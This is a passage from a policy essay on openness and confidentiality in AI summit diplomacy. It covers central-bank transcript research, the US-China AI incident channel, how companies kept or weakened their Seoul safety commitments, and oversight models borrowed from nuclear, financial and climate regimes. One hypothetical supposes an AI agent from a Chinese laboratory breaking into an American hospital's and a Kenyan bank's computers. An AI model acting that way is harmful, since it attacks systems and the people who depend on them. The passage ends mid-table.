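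Only the conformity supports Greenspan's view, and the discipline seems to have been at least as important. After 1993, newcomers had more influence over what their colleagues, particularly Greenspan, went on to discuss. They argued less, but were presumably contributing more useful information.

The more recent *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) goes further in favour of publication. It examines 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. With publication, disagreement with the chairman fell by about ten percentage points among the governors, who work in Washington, and by about four points among the presidents of the regional banks. Yet the paper estimates that members became more likely to recommend the right policy overall, although their recommendations improved in recessions and worsened in booms. Its main explanation is that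 members suppressed their usual leanings towards high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased. This estimate is less certain than the fall in disagreement because it depends on a mathematical model in which each state of the economy has one correct policy. Even so, it suggests that the amount of dissent is not a reliable measure of how good decisions are.

### Ministers, lobbyists and long lunches

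Central bankers are experts who share a goal, while delegates at a summit represent governments with different interests. Ministers in the Council of the European Union, who negotiate laws on behalf of their countries, are a closer match. In *Striking a Pose* (2013), the political scientist James Cross found that governments there tended to take more extreme positions when their negotiations were more open, which is the posturing Stasavage's model predicts. But openness was not randomly assigned, so the more open negotiations may also have concerned more contentious laws.

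Ministers can also respond to openness by moving their discussions out of the formal meeting. Kleine (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, counted the informal, unminuted breaks in Council meetings from 1990 to 2019. Ministers used these breaks much more over the period, especially at lunchtime, and often discussed the most controversial subjects in them. The breaks were more common after reforms had opened up the formal meetings, and when ministers had reason to fear a Eurosceptic reaction at home. Televising a summit's plenary would therefore probably move the real discussion into informal breaks.

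Something similar seems to have happened at the Federal Reserve. Swank and colleagues cite Laurence Meyer, a former governor, who wrote that the governors met the day before the main meeting and that the serious exchange of ideas took place there. Hansen and colleagues are less worried about such meetings, partly because American law discourages the whole committee from meeting informally. No law stops ministers at an AI summit from doing so. Hansen and colleagues also found stronger effects of publicity when they looked only at the regional presidents, who were less likely to talk to Greenspan beforehand.

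Daniel Naurin's *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007) casts doubt on the idea that publicity makes companies less selfish. Some defenders of openness hope it will, because an executive cannot easily ask for a favour in front of the people it would harm. Naurin compared business lobbyists' private letters to officials with their public arguments, and found that publicity did little to make the lobbyists more public-spirited. They already appealed to the public interest in private, because they had to persuade officials who were supposed to serve it. An AI executive who talks about saving lives on camera may well say the same thing in private.

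Privacy may matter more for people who are excluded from the talks. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of disputes at the World Trade Organization, accepts that governments are more likely to settle behind closed doors but argues that they can use privacy to make deals at other countries' expense. Agranov and Tergiman's *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment in which people competing for a share of a prize used private messages to make deals with whoever had the power to divide it. When the researchers made all messages public, the shares became more equal. The subjects had no voters at home to impress, so the experiment cannot capture the main danger of openness. It is still relevant to a summit like the Élysée meeting, where a small group discussed rules that would affect almost everyone else.

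### From central banks to AI summits

The Federal Reserve studies probably apply best to meetings of experts. Scientists from several safety institutes arguing about whether a test result is alarming are doing much the same work as economists arguing about inflation. A newcomer who suspects that everyone else has misread the result may keep quiet if she knows the public will read her words. But the prospect of publication might also make her prepare more carefully, as it did the newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee. Similarly, a company executive who expects a transcript may bring test results to a summit instead of anecdotes.

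The studies offer much less evidence about sessions where leaders read statements their officials have already cleared. Such sessions have little spontaneous debate for publicity to damage, so the need for frankness is a weak reason to close them. It is a much stronger reason to close the sherpas' talks in the preceding weeks, because governments make their concessions there. Hosts do broadcast the speeches and close the negotiations, which is roughly what they should do under Stasavage's model, at least where walkouts are likely.

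The size of the effects at the Federal Reserve does not carry over to summits. The Federal Reserve published its transcripts after five years, and a live broadcast would presumably have a stronger effect on what people said. Committee members also had to reach a decision eight times a year, whereas governments can leave a summit without one, so breakdown is a more serious risk at summits. But AI summit texts are voluntary and mostly vague, so a government gives up little by signing and has less reason to walk out than it would over a binding treaty.

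None of this research measured whether governments keep the commitments they make in private talks, so it does not show whether confidentiality makes those commitments firmer or vaguer.

### The US-China dialogue on AI

The United States and China began talking about AI incidents in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting new rules. On Sunday 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out American export controls on advanced chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal. The Chinese account, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026), described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive",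 a phrase that reveals little about what was said.

Two days later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before he appeared with Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, saw this as an early sign that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy.

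The next day, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a further exchange in November, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported. The leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Of everything in the agreement, outsiders may be able to check this wording most easily.

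By 10 November, Bessent had said that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerts. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump again opposed global regulation of AI, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

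#### Did secrecy make the talks possible?

On a favourable reading, these talks could only have happened in private. Trump had told his supporters that he would accept no outside control of AI. If he had negotiated with China in public, critics could have accused him at every draft of giving in to the country he most often names as America's rival. In private, Bessent could discuss a narrow, practical measure and later present it as a way to avoid misunderstandings. On the Chinese side, Xi wanted the United States to loosen its chip controls, and in public his officials might have felt obliged to demand this before discussing anything else.

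This is what Stasavage's model would predict, and it may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. Only the details of the talks stayed private. Journalists knew about Bessent's proposal within a day, before China had answered it, and the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the dialogue had taken place. Trump's statements were also mostly about regulation, and an alert channel is not regulation, so he might have accepted the channel in public too, though there is no way to test this.

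#### Is there anything to hold either side to?

On an unfavourable reading, the privacy has left the two governments with no commitment that anyone can check. A week after Bessent's speech in November, it was still unclear which incidents would trigger an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The agreement on military decisions became public through a remark in a television interview, which makes it hard to tell whether a person must approve each strike or only supervise a system that chooses its own targets.

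Suppose an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory breaks into an American hospital's computers, and China waits a month before telling Washington. China has broken its word if the two governments privately agreed to send alerts within a day, but not if they agreed only to share serious concerns when appropriate. American voters could not tell whether China had broken its word, and both governments might prefer that.

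None of the four reasons for confidentiality requires keeping the rules for sending alerts secret. An alert's contents should stay secret at first because they may describe a flaw that attackers could still use, but the rules contain no such information. In 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. They published the agreement, including the route of the cable, and kept the messages private. Now that Washington and Beijing have finished bargaining over whether to have a channel, they could likewise publish a definition of a serious incident, a deadline for reporting one and the name of the office that answers.

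Each government has some hold over the other, because it knows what the other agreed to and can complain privately or stop sending its own alerts if the other stays silent. That may be enough to make a channel between two rivals work, but it does not help other countries that the same incident could harm. If the agent that entered the American hospital had also entered a bank in Nairobi, Kenya would have had no right to a warning from either government, and no published rule to cite when it asked why none had come.

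## Whether the published promises were kept

The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the best available test of whether anyone keeps summit promises, because 16 named companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. Ten have now done so, but outside assessors have found most of the frameworks vague, and several companies have since weakened the promises in them.

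### Who published a framework

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, announced its grades for the 16 companies nine days after the deadline. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker compared what each company had published with the components of the promise. Ten companies had not publicly fulfilled every component. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The ten included Meta, which had published a framework on time, so the grades depended on content as well as publication.

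Four more companies later joined the commitments, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu.ai, which now calls itself Z.ai. METR lists the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices such as phones.

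The number of companies with published frameworks then stopped rising. For *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu collected every public version of these frameworks in September 2026 and still found only 12 companies that had published one.

Mistral is the most awkward case among the companies that have not published a safety framework. In Seoul it promised to publish one by the summit in Paris, its home city, but it missed that deadline. It signed the Paris Call at the Élysée 21 months later. It has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires companies to keep a safety framework and send updates to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may have seen a document that the public has not.

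### How assessors graded the frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the companies' policies without grading them. Every policy in METR's first comparison, from August 2024, used capability thresholds, so the companies that published early had at least adopted the structure set out in the Seoul text. It is harder to establish whether an outsider could tell that a model had crossed one of these thresholds.

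Most of the frameworks fall short of the published promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues for the safety group SaferAI, graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned more credit than a phrase like "we may consider". Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. The median score for measures against loss of control, one of the two dangers the Seoul ministers singled out, was 6%.

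The scores are low partly because the companies were measured against aviation and nuclear power, which had decades to develop their practices. A better comparison is with what AI companies have already promised. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of the best promises came from companies that do not build the most capable models, and such companies may find it easy to promise a pause they never expect to need.

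The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also grades frameworks, as one of six subjects. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so companies may suspect it of marking them down, but its ranking of the leading companies is broadly similar to SaferAI's. The table also includes the institute's grades from six months earlier, published in its *AI Safety Index* (2025).

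| Signatory | Framework published | SaferAI score, 2025 | Institute's framework grade, December 2025 | Institute's framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| G42 | Yes | 24% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C+ | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
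| Amazon | Yes | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D+ | D |
| Nvidia | Yes | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | Yes | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | Yes | 10% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | Yes | 8% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Zhipu.ai (Z.ai) | No | None | D- | D- |
| Mistral AI | No | None | Not graded | F |

The assessors disagree most visibly about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta describes concrete scenarios in which its models could cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Assessors who also count safety research and reports on individual models tend to prefer Google DeepMind. G42's third place also warrants caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

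### What companies changed afterwards

A grade applies to one version of a framework, and companies can revise their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions of seven companies' frameworks, promise by promise. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a company had to do, when it had to act or how firmly it had promised. Of the 306 material changes to existing promises, 75% weakened the promise, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 promises, and if these count as changes too, that share falls to just under half. The 75% figure is therefore a fair description of what happened to old promises, but it overstates how much the frameworks as a whole shrank.

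Where a company published an account of its revision, readers could not have identified 64% of the material changes from that account. This figure uses a strict standard, which counts a change as unidentified if the company mentioned only the general subject or did not say whether the promise had been weakened or strengthened. If mentioning the subject is enough, the figure falls to 30%. Companies disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings under the strict standard, but almost equally often under the lenient one.

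| Company and versions | Earlier promise | Later promise | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Pause or delay if safety procedures fall behind | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Did not mention it |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | Continue to enable access for outside researchers and governments | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Did not mention it |
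| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold if AI research speeds up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Threshold if it speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Said only that it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | "Do not release" a model at the high-risk threshold | "Deploy with mitigations" that reduce the risk to moderate | Stated the change |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Let outside experts test safeguards | May show them unredacted publications | Published no account |

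A company can weaken a promise without making its models more dangerous. Meta can now release a high-risk model if it has strong evidence that its safeguards work, which could be sensible if the evidence is good. Google DeepMind's change is harder to defend, because an outsider could at least try to check whether research had doubled in speed.

Some revisions went the other way. Google DeepMind's next version strengthened ten promises and weakened six, and Meta's 2026 revision added 57 new ones.

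One weakness of Zhu's figures is that no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu used Anthropic's model, Claude, for the first coding and Claude models for all the reliability checks, although Anthropic's policy supplied more of the material than any other company's. Using Claude does not seem to have favored Anthropic, since dropping its revisions would lower the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%. A second human coder would still be reassuring, especially on which changes a company had properly announced, where the models disagreed most.

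#### Whether a company may loosen its own limit

Anthropic's version 3.0, of February 2026, is the revision that bears most on the Seoul promise. Anthropic had said it would pause training unilaterally if a model needed stronger security than the company could provide. In the new version, it promises to delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic explained the change at length, saying it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Its reasoning is easy to follow, because a pause by one careful company might achieve little if less careful ones carried on.

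The Seoul promise to stop at a threshold has no exception for companies with close rivals. Anthropic could reply that it has only changed its threshold, since each company sets its own. If that is allowed, no one can show that a company broke the promise as long as it revises its policy before releasing the model.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also made their safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. If each company may relax its safeguards when another does, one company's lapse could weaken the safeguards at all of them.

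Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's reviewers thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Yet the same reviewers had raised their grades for Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks over the previous six months. Both companies had added a lot of new material, and a grade that averages several indicators can rise even when a company drops its most important promise.

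### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known accusation that a company broke a promise made in Seoul concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no report on its safety tests. In early April, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued that this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit.

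A Google executive said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that the company had already run safety tests. But by then Google had offered the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Twenty-two days after the release, it published a short model card, a document describing how a model works and how the company tested it. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with specific results, which mentioned outside testers without naming them, according to TIME.

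Four months later, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now carries 63 names, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures and a former defence secretary, Des Browne. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They wanted Google to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to state which outsiders had tested each model and when.

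A Google spokesperson said the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI", the AI Security Institute. Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as other testers. But it told the magazine that the British institute had received the model only after its release. Google's statement was accurate but misleading, because most readers would assume that a safety check comes before hundreds of millions of people get the product.

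Whether Google broke its promise depends on which part of it one reads:

- **Testing before deployment.** Google said it had run tests before the release, and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise. The Seoul text asks for outside evaluators only "as appropriate", so giving the institute the model late was not clearly a breach.
- **Public transparency.** The text sets no deadline for a report on each model. Google could say that it published one within five weeks. The parliamentarians' letter complains of a "minimal" model card and doesn't mention the longer document of 28 April.
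- **Explaining the role of outsiders.** Google's position is weakest here. It had promised to disclose how outsiders such as governments were involved, if at all, but it did not say that the British institute had tested the model until August, after it had failed to answer an earlier question from the press.

Google probably kept its promises only in part. It did most of what it had promised, but late, and gave some of the information only when journalists and politicians demanded it.

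### Public pressure as enforcement

The dispute suggests that public pressure can get a company to release information. After the letter, Google named its testers, although it accepted none of the letter's three demands in its statement. By August, the model had been available for five months, so the disclosure was little help to anyone who wanted to know in March whether the model was safe to use.

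Campaigners also put more pressure on some companies than on others. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, told TIME that the campaign had concentrated on Google because it was nearby (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London). OpenAI had taken as long as Google, 22 days, to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, and xAI had still published none for Grok 4, released in July. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) adds that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider the model a frontier model. OpenAI, like Google with its "experimental" defence, decided for itself that the promise did not apply.

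A missing report is also unusually easy to spot. Journalists noticed it within days, and PauseAI volunteers could explain it to their MPs in an email. Few people would write to an MP about a wording change such as Google's replacement of "2x" with "historical rates". Readers could not have identified most of the changes in Zhu's sample from the companies' own accounts, so public pressure can't do much about them unless somebody compares the versions line by line.

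Law can enforce some promises that public pressure does not. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework and to justify any material change within 30 days, and it can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. This makes part of the Seoul promise compulsory for the biggest American companies, but it also gives them a reason to promise less, because they cannot be fined for breaking commitments they have removed. Zhu's figures do not show this happening so far. The share of weakenings in revisions was 78% before the law took effect and 72% afterwards, though there were too few revisions to determine the law's effect.

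### Turning compliance into a score

SaferAI's percentages measure how good a framework is, whereas a compliance score measures how far a signatory kept its promises. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored compliance with G7 summit promises since the 1990s. It gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply, then averages the scores. Adding 1 to the average and multiplying by 50 converts it to a score from 0 to 100.

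Suppose 20 companies promise to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds before a summit. An assessor who accepts any reasonable document finds that 12 complied fully, four partly and four not at all. If full compliance scores +1, partial compliance 0 and noncompliance −1, the average is (12 − 4) ÷ 20, or +0.4. This converts to 70% on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%.

A second, stricter assessor counts the promise as kept only if the company met the deadline and outsiders could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Six of the 12 successful companies were late or used thresholds such as "unacceptable risk", so she lowers them to partial compliance. The four partial cases had set no thresholds, so she counts them as failures. These changes lower the average to (6 − 8) ÷ 20, or −0.1, and the score to 45%. A headline writer could report from the first assessment that most companies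 had kept their word and from the second that most had not, although the companies' conduct was the same.

The real record of the Seoul promise gives an even wider range:

| Case and reading of the promise | Full | Partial | None | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, lenient | 12 | 4 | 4 | +0.4 | 70% |
| Invented example, strict | 6 | 6 | 8 | −0.1 | 45% |
| Real: published a framework for severe risks by December 2025 | 12 | 2 | 6 | +0.3 | 65% |
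| Real: met every component by February 2025 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| Real: defined acceptable risk in terms outsiders can verify | 0 | 12 | 8 | −0.4 | 30% |

The first real score is based on METR's list, with IBM and Samsung counted as partial cases. The second is based on the Midas Project's results for the original 16 signatories, with its six F grades counted as failures. For the third, all 12 published frameworks count as partial because SaferAI scored each of them below 25% on this point. None of these organisations calculated the scores used here, and another assessor could reasonably classify one or two companies differently.

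The middle reading is probably the fairest for judging what companies did by the deadline, because they had promised thresholds as well as a document. The strictest reading goes somewhat beyond the text, which sets no standard for how precise a threshold must be. But it comes closest to what the public needs, since a threshold nobody can check does not restrain anyone. An assessor who publishes only one number should therefore print the wording of the promise and the rule for each score next to it.

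### Checks on governments' own promises

The Midas Project, METR, SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and Zhu assess companies. There appears to be no regular scorecard for what governments promised in the AI Summit series. The G7 Research Group and its sister group for the G20 score selected promises from those leaders' meetings, so they might assess Britain's Manchester Compact if the G20 adopts it.

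Governments are harder to score, partly because a government that promised to "work together" on a risk could cite almost any meeting as evidence that it had done so. If an assessor gave +1 to every signatory of a vague declaration, that summit would look more successful than one where governments made a difficult promise and half of them kept it.

Three of the promises governments made at Bletchley and Seoul are specific enough to judge. Governments kept two, on the scientific report and the network of safety institutes, but let the third, on shared risk thresholds, lapse. Scoring the governments as a group, with +1 for each promise kept and −1 for the one that lapsed, gives an average of +0.33, or 67% when converted to a 0–100% scale.

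The score looks respectable partly because it gives a scientific report the same weight as a limit on dangerous models. If the thresholds count three times as much as each of the other promises, the score drops to 40%. No formula can determine the right weights, but someone who thinks catastrophic risk is the reason to hold these summits should give the failed promise on thresholds far more weight than the average does.

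### Published policies and actual practice

All these assessments rely mainly on what companies publish, and a company may not follow its own policy. xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, yet it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues cite evidence that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for cyberattacks in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August, no longer contained the draft's specific capability thresholds. In a simple count of published frameworks, xAI would still have moved from partial to full compliance that month, because it had replaced a draft with a finished document.

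SaferAI's scores can also understate what a company has done. A company might test its models thoroughly but publish little about it, perhaps because its lawyers worry about liability. SaferAI would give it a low score, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a company that ran no tests.

An audit would help tell them apart, but few companies have promised one that goes far enough. In the versions that SaferAI graded, G42 promised annual external audits of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had held the right meetings and written the right reports about a model without judging whether the model was dangerous.

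Keeping a promise also does not mean that the risk has fallen. Google kept part of its promise to be transparent by publishing the 17-page document it added in April 2025. In it, Google reported that its newest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had made "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, which moved it closer to being dangerous, though the improvements were not yet dangerous themselves.

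## Ways to check confidential talks from outside

Hosts can borrow from other fields to keep some AI talks private without asking the public to take the results on trust. Nuclear inspectors, financial regulators and climate negotiators have combined secrecy with public checking for decades, and a treaty on environmental rights has led to guidelines on when international meetings may exclude people. All of these arrangements would need changes to suit an AI summit, and hosts could learn as much from their failures as from their successes.

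### Nuclear inspections

All but ten states have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Each state declares how much material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the sites and keep them under surveillance, as Mauricio Baker explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

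Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see industrial secrets, which the agency must protect under its agreements with states. The 35 governments on its board receive confidential reports on individual countries. The agency also publishes an annual statement that names the states where it is satisfied but leaves out the measurements. Anyone can therefore learn that inspectors were satisfied with Japan's nuclear programme without learning how a Japanese plant works.

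The agency's worst failure was in Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors regularly visited the buildings Iraq had declared and reported no serious problem, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. Many people had assumed that a conclusion about declared material applied to the whole country. The agency has since gained wider rights of access, but only in states that agree to them.

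Even a correct finding by inspectors may not prevent a crisis, because governments decide how to respond to it. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Brundage concludes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that a similar agency for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises.

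### Peer reviews of money-laundering controls

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, is closer to an AI summit because its standards, 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, are not a treaty. Experts from other governments read a country's laws, visit for about two weeks, and question officials, police and banks, sometimes about confidential cases. FATF members debate the draft report in private, then publish it with ratings. They also publish lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and foreign banks tend to become more cautious about dealing with those countries.

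The reviewers rate a country's laws separately from how well those laws work. An assessor of AI companies could likewise rate a company's published policies separately from its conduct. In the summer of 2025, for example, xAI improved its published framework but released a model without a safety report.

The ratings also show the system's main failure. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory rules on paper, but most were much less effective at stopping criminals. Some governments have used the standards as an excuse to restrict charities they disliked. Full reviews of each country are also several years apart, and an AI company could release several generations of models between them.

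The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) debates its country ratings in private, so outsiders cannot tell whether a powerful country has persuaded other members to raise its rating. An AI summit that copied this system should publish the reviewers' first ratings next to the final ones.

### Observers at climate talks

Campaign groups, businesses, trade unions, universities and other organisations send accredited observers to the annual UN climate conferences. Observers can watch the plenary sessions and usually the contact groups, where delegates work through a text, unless a third of the governments object or the chair closes the meeting. Delegates can also move to informal consultations, which they often close to observers. In 2011 governments agreed that the first and last of these consultations may be open when no contact group covers the subject.

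Most people cannot attend the negotiations, but they can read the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* from the research institute IISD. Its writers sit in on the talks and report each day, often naming the countries that supported or opposed a paragraph. A separate section, "In the Corridors", describes the mood without naming anyone. Voters can therefore learn within a day that their government tried to weaken a clause, which they could not do for the talks at the Élysée.

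The system broke down at Copenhagen in 2009. The organisers had accredited far more people than the hall could hold and kept most observers out in the last days. Leaders from fewer than 30 countries then wrote the Copenhagen Accord in a closed room, and the full conference merely "took note" of it. Observer badges also go to lobbyists. Campaigners counted more than 2,400 people linked to the fossil fuel industry at the 2023 conference in Dubai.

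### The Aarhus Convention

The Aarhus Convention of 1998 gives people in its member states, mostly in Europe and Central Asia, rights to environmental information and a say in environmental decisions. Its members must also promote these principles in international environmental talks, and the Almaty Guidelines of 2005 explain how. Under them, hosts should let the public concerned take part at every relevant stage, unless they have a reasonable basis for excluding people under clear standards, preferably published in advance. Hosts should also provide documents early enough for people to use them.

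Campaigners have had to argue for access at AI summits. The guidelines would instead require a host to justify refusing it. India, for example, would have had to explain why company heads could attend the fourth day in New Delhi but civil society groups could not.

The guidelines are not binding, but the convention has an independent committee that hears complaints from the public and publishes its findings. The committee's weakness is that governments decide what to do about the findings. When it found in 2017 that the European Union gave the public too little access to its courts, the EU resisted, and the members did not endorse the finding until 2021. Belarus left the convention in 2022, after the other members penalised it for its treatment of environmental campaigners.

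France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom belong to the convention, but the United States, China and India do not. It also covers only environmental matters, so most AI safety sessions fall outside it. A session on the energy and water use of data centres might be an exception. Participants in a preparatory workshop wanted the 2027 Geneva summit to discuss that topic, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). The Swiss government could easily apply the convention's standard to the other sessions too.

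### Six measures for an AI summit

These arrangements suggest six measures, listed roughly from easiest to hardest. The third column uses the four questions citizens may ask about progress: what participants said, what they promised, whether they kept their promises, and whether the risk fell.

| Measure | Closest model | Question it helps to answer | Cost in candour or security |
|---|---|---|---|
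| Publish the guest list and agenda beforehand | Almaty Guidelines | None directly, but people learn whom to ask what was said | Almost none, if travel times stay secret |
| Admit observers | Climate talks | What participants said | Some candour; delegates may move the bargaining elsewhere |
| Issue a reasoned summary of each closed session | *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, with names removed | What participants said and what their promises mean | Little candour |
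| Release records after a fixed delay | Federal Reserve transcripts | What each government said and promised | More candour; some passages must stay secret |
| Report progress on earlier promises | FATF reviews | Whether they kept the promise | None in the room, but governments may promise less |
| Appoint an independent reviewer | IAEA inspections | Whether they kept the promise and, with repeated tests, whether the risk fell | A leak could expose trade secrets or help attackers |

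A guest list is most useful if it covers each session separately. The Bletchley list, for example, did not show who joined the small group on the second day. The list should also name the people who will speak for each company, because a chief executive can promise things that a policy adviser cannot.

Observers at a summit would see little of the negotiation, because sherpas finish most of the text before it opens. Observers would be more useful in the earlier talks, but their presence there would also do more to discourage candour. A reasonable compromise is to admit a few observers, chosen by outside groups, to the first and last of the sherpas' meetings. They could then compare the proposals under discussion at the start with those that remained at the end.

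A reasoned summary should list the main proposals that participants rejected and their reasons for rejecting them, even if it names nobody. A host might be tempted to leave out an embarrassing proposal, so anyone who attended should be free to publish a short correction.

The best time to release fuller records may be when the next summit closes, because by then negotiators no longer need to hide their fallback positions for that meeting. If officials remove details that could still help an attacker, they should explain each deletion and set a date to review it.

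For progress reports, a host could send each signatory its earlier promises, ask what it has done to keep them, and publish the answers. The published list should show a blank next to any promise without an answer. A blank next to "shared risk thresholds" would at least have made it harder for 27 governments and the EU to let that promise lapse.

The reviewer needs the widest access, covering test results, incident reports and any side agreements. She would publish whether each promise was kept, broken or impossible to judge, and list every refused request for evidence. The Iraq case is a good reason to require her to state what she did not examine. Britain already has a similar role, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government who reads secret material and publishes reports.

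The host of the next summit could and should introduce the guest lists, summaries and progress reports without waiting for a new institution. The independent reviewer would be the most valuable of the six, because nobody else could rule out a secret exception. But governments and companies would have to agree to let her in, which could take years.

### What governments have offered so far

The Paris Call's public repository is the closest thing to a progress report that companies have agreed to. It could help people judge whether promises were kept and whether models are becoming more dangerous. Because signatories may withhold sensitive findings, the reviewer should read the unpublished results and confirm that they do not contradict the published ones. The network of safety institutes is an obvious candidate to run the repository because, according to the Dutch government, the signatories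 recognised its role in making test results more comparable and more accessible to different regions.

The independent oversight that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown goes further, but it concerns advanced models. Unless its designers widen its scope, an overseer could report that a company's tests were poor, but not that a government had ignored them. The summit was slightly more open than most press accounts suggested, since allAfrica linked to a UN Web TV page for Guterres's conversation with Mia Mottley.

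The United States will also resist any new institution. Before the December 2026 leaders' summit in Miami, a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Appointing one reviewer, or giving an existing body more work, might avoid this objection.

By early December 2026, the hosts of the 2027 meetings had published much more about their themes than about access:

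| Measure | Global Dialogue, New York, May | AI Summit, Geneva, June | British G20 presidency |
|---|---|---|---|
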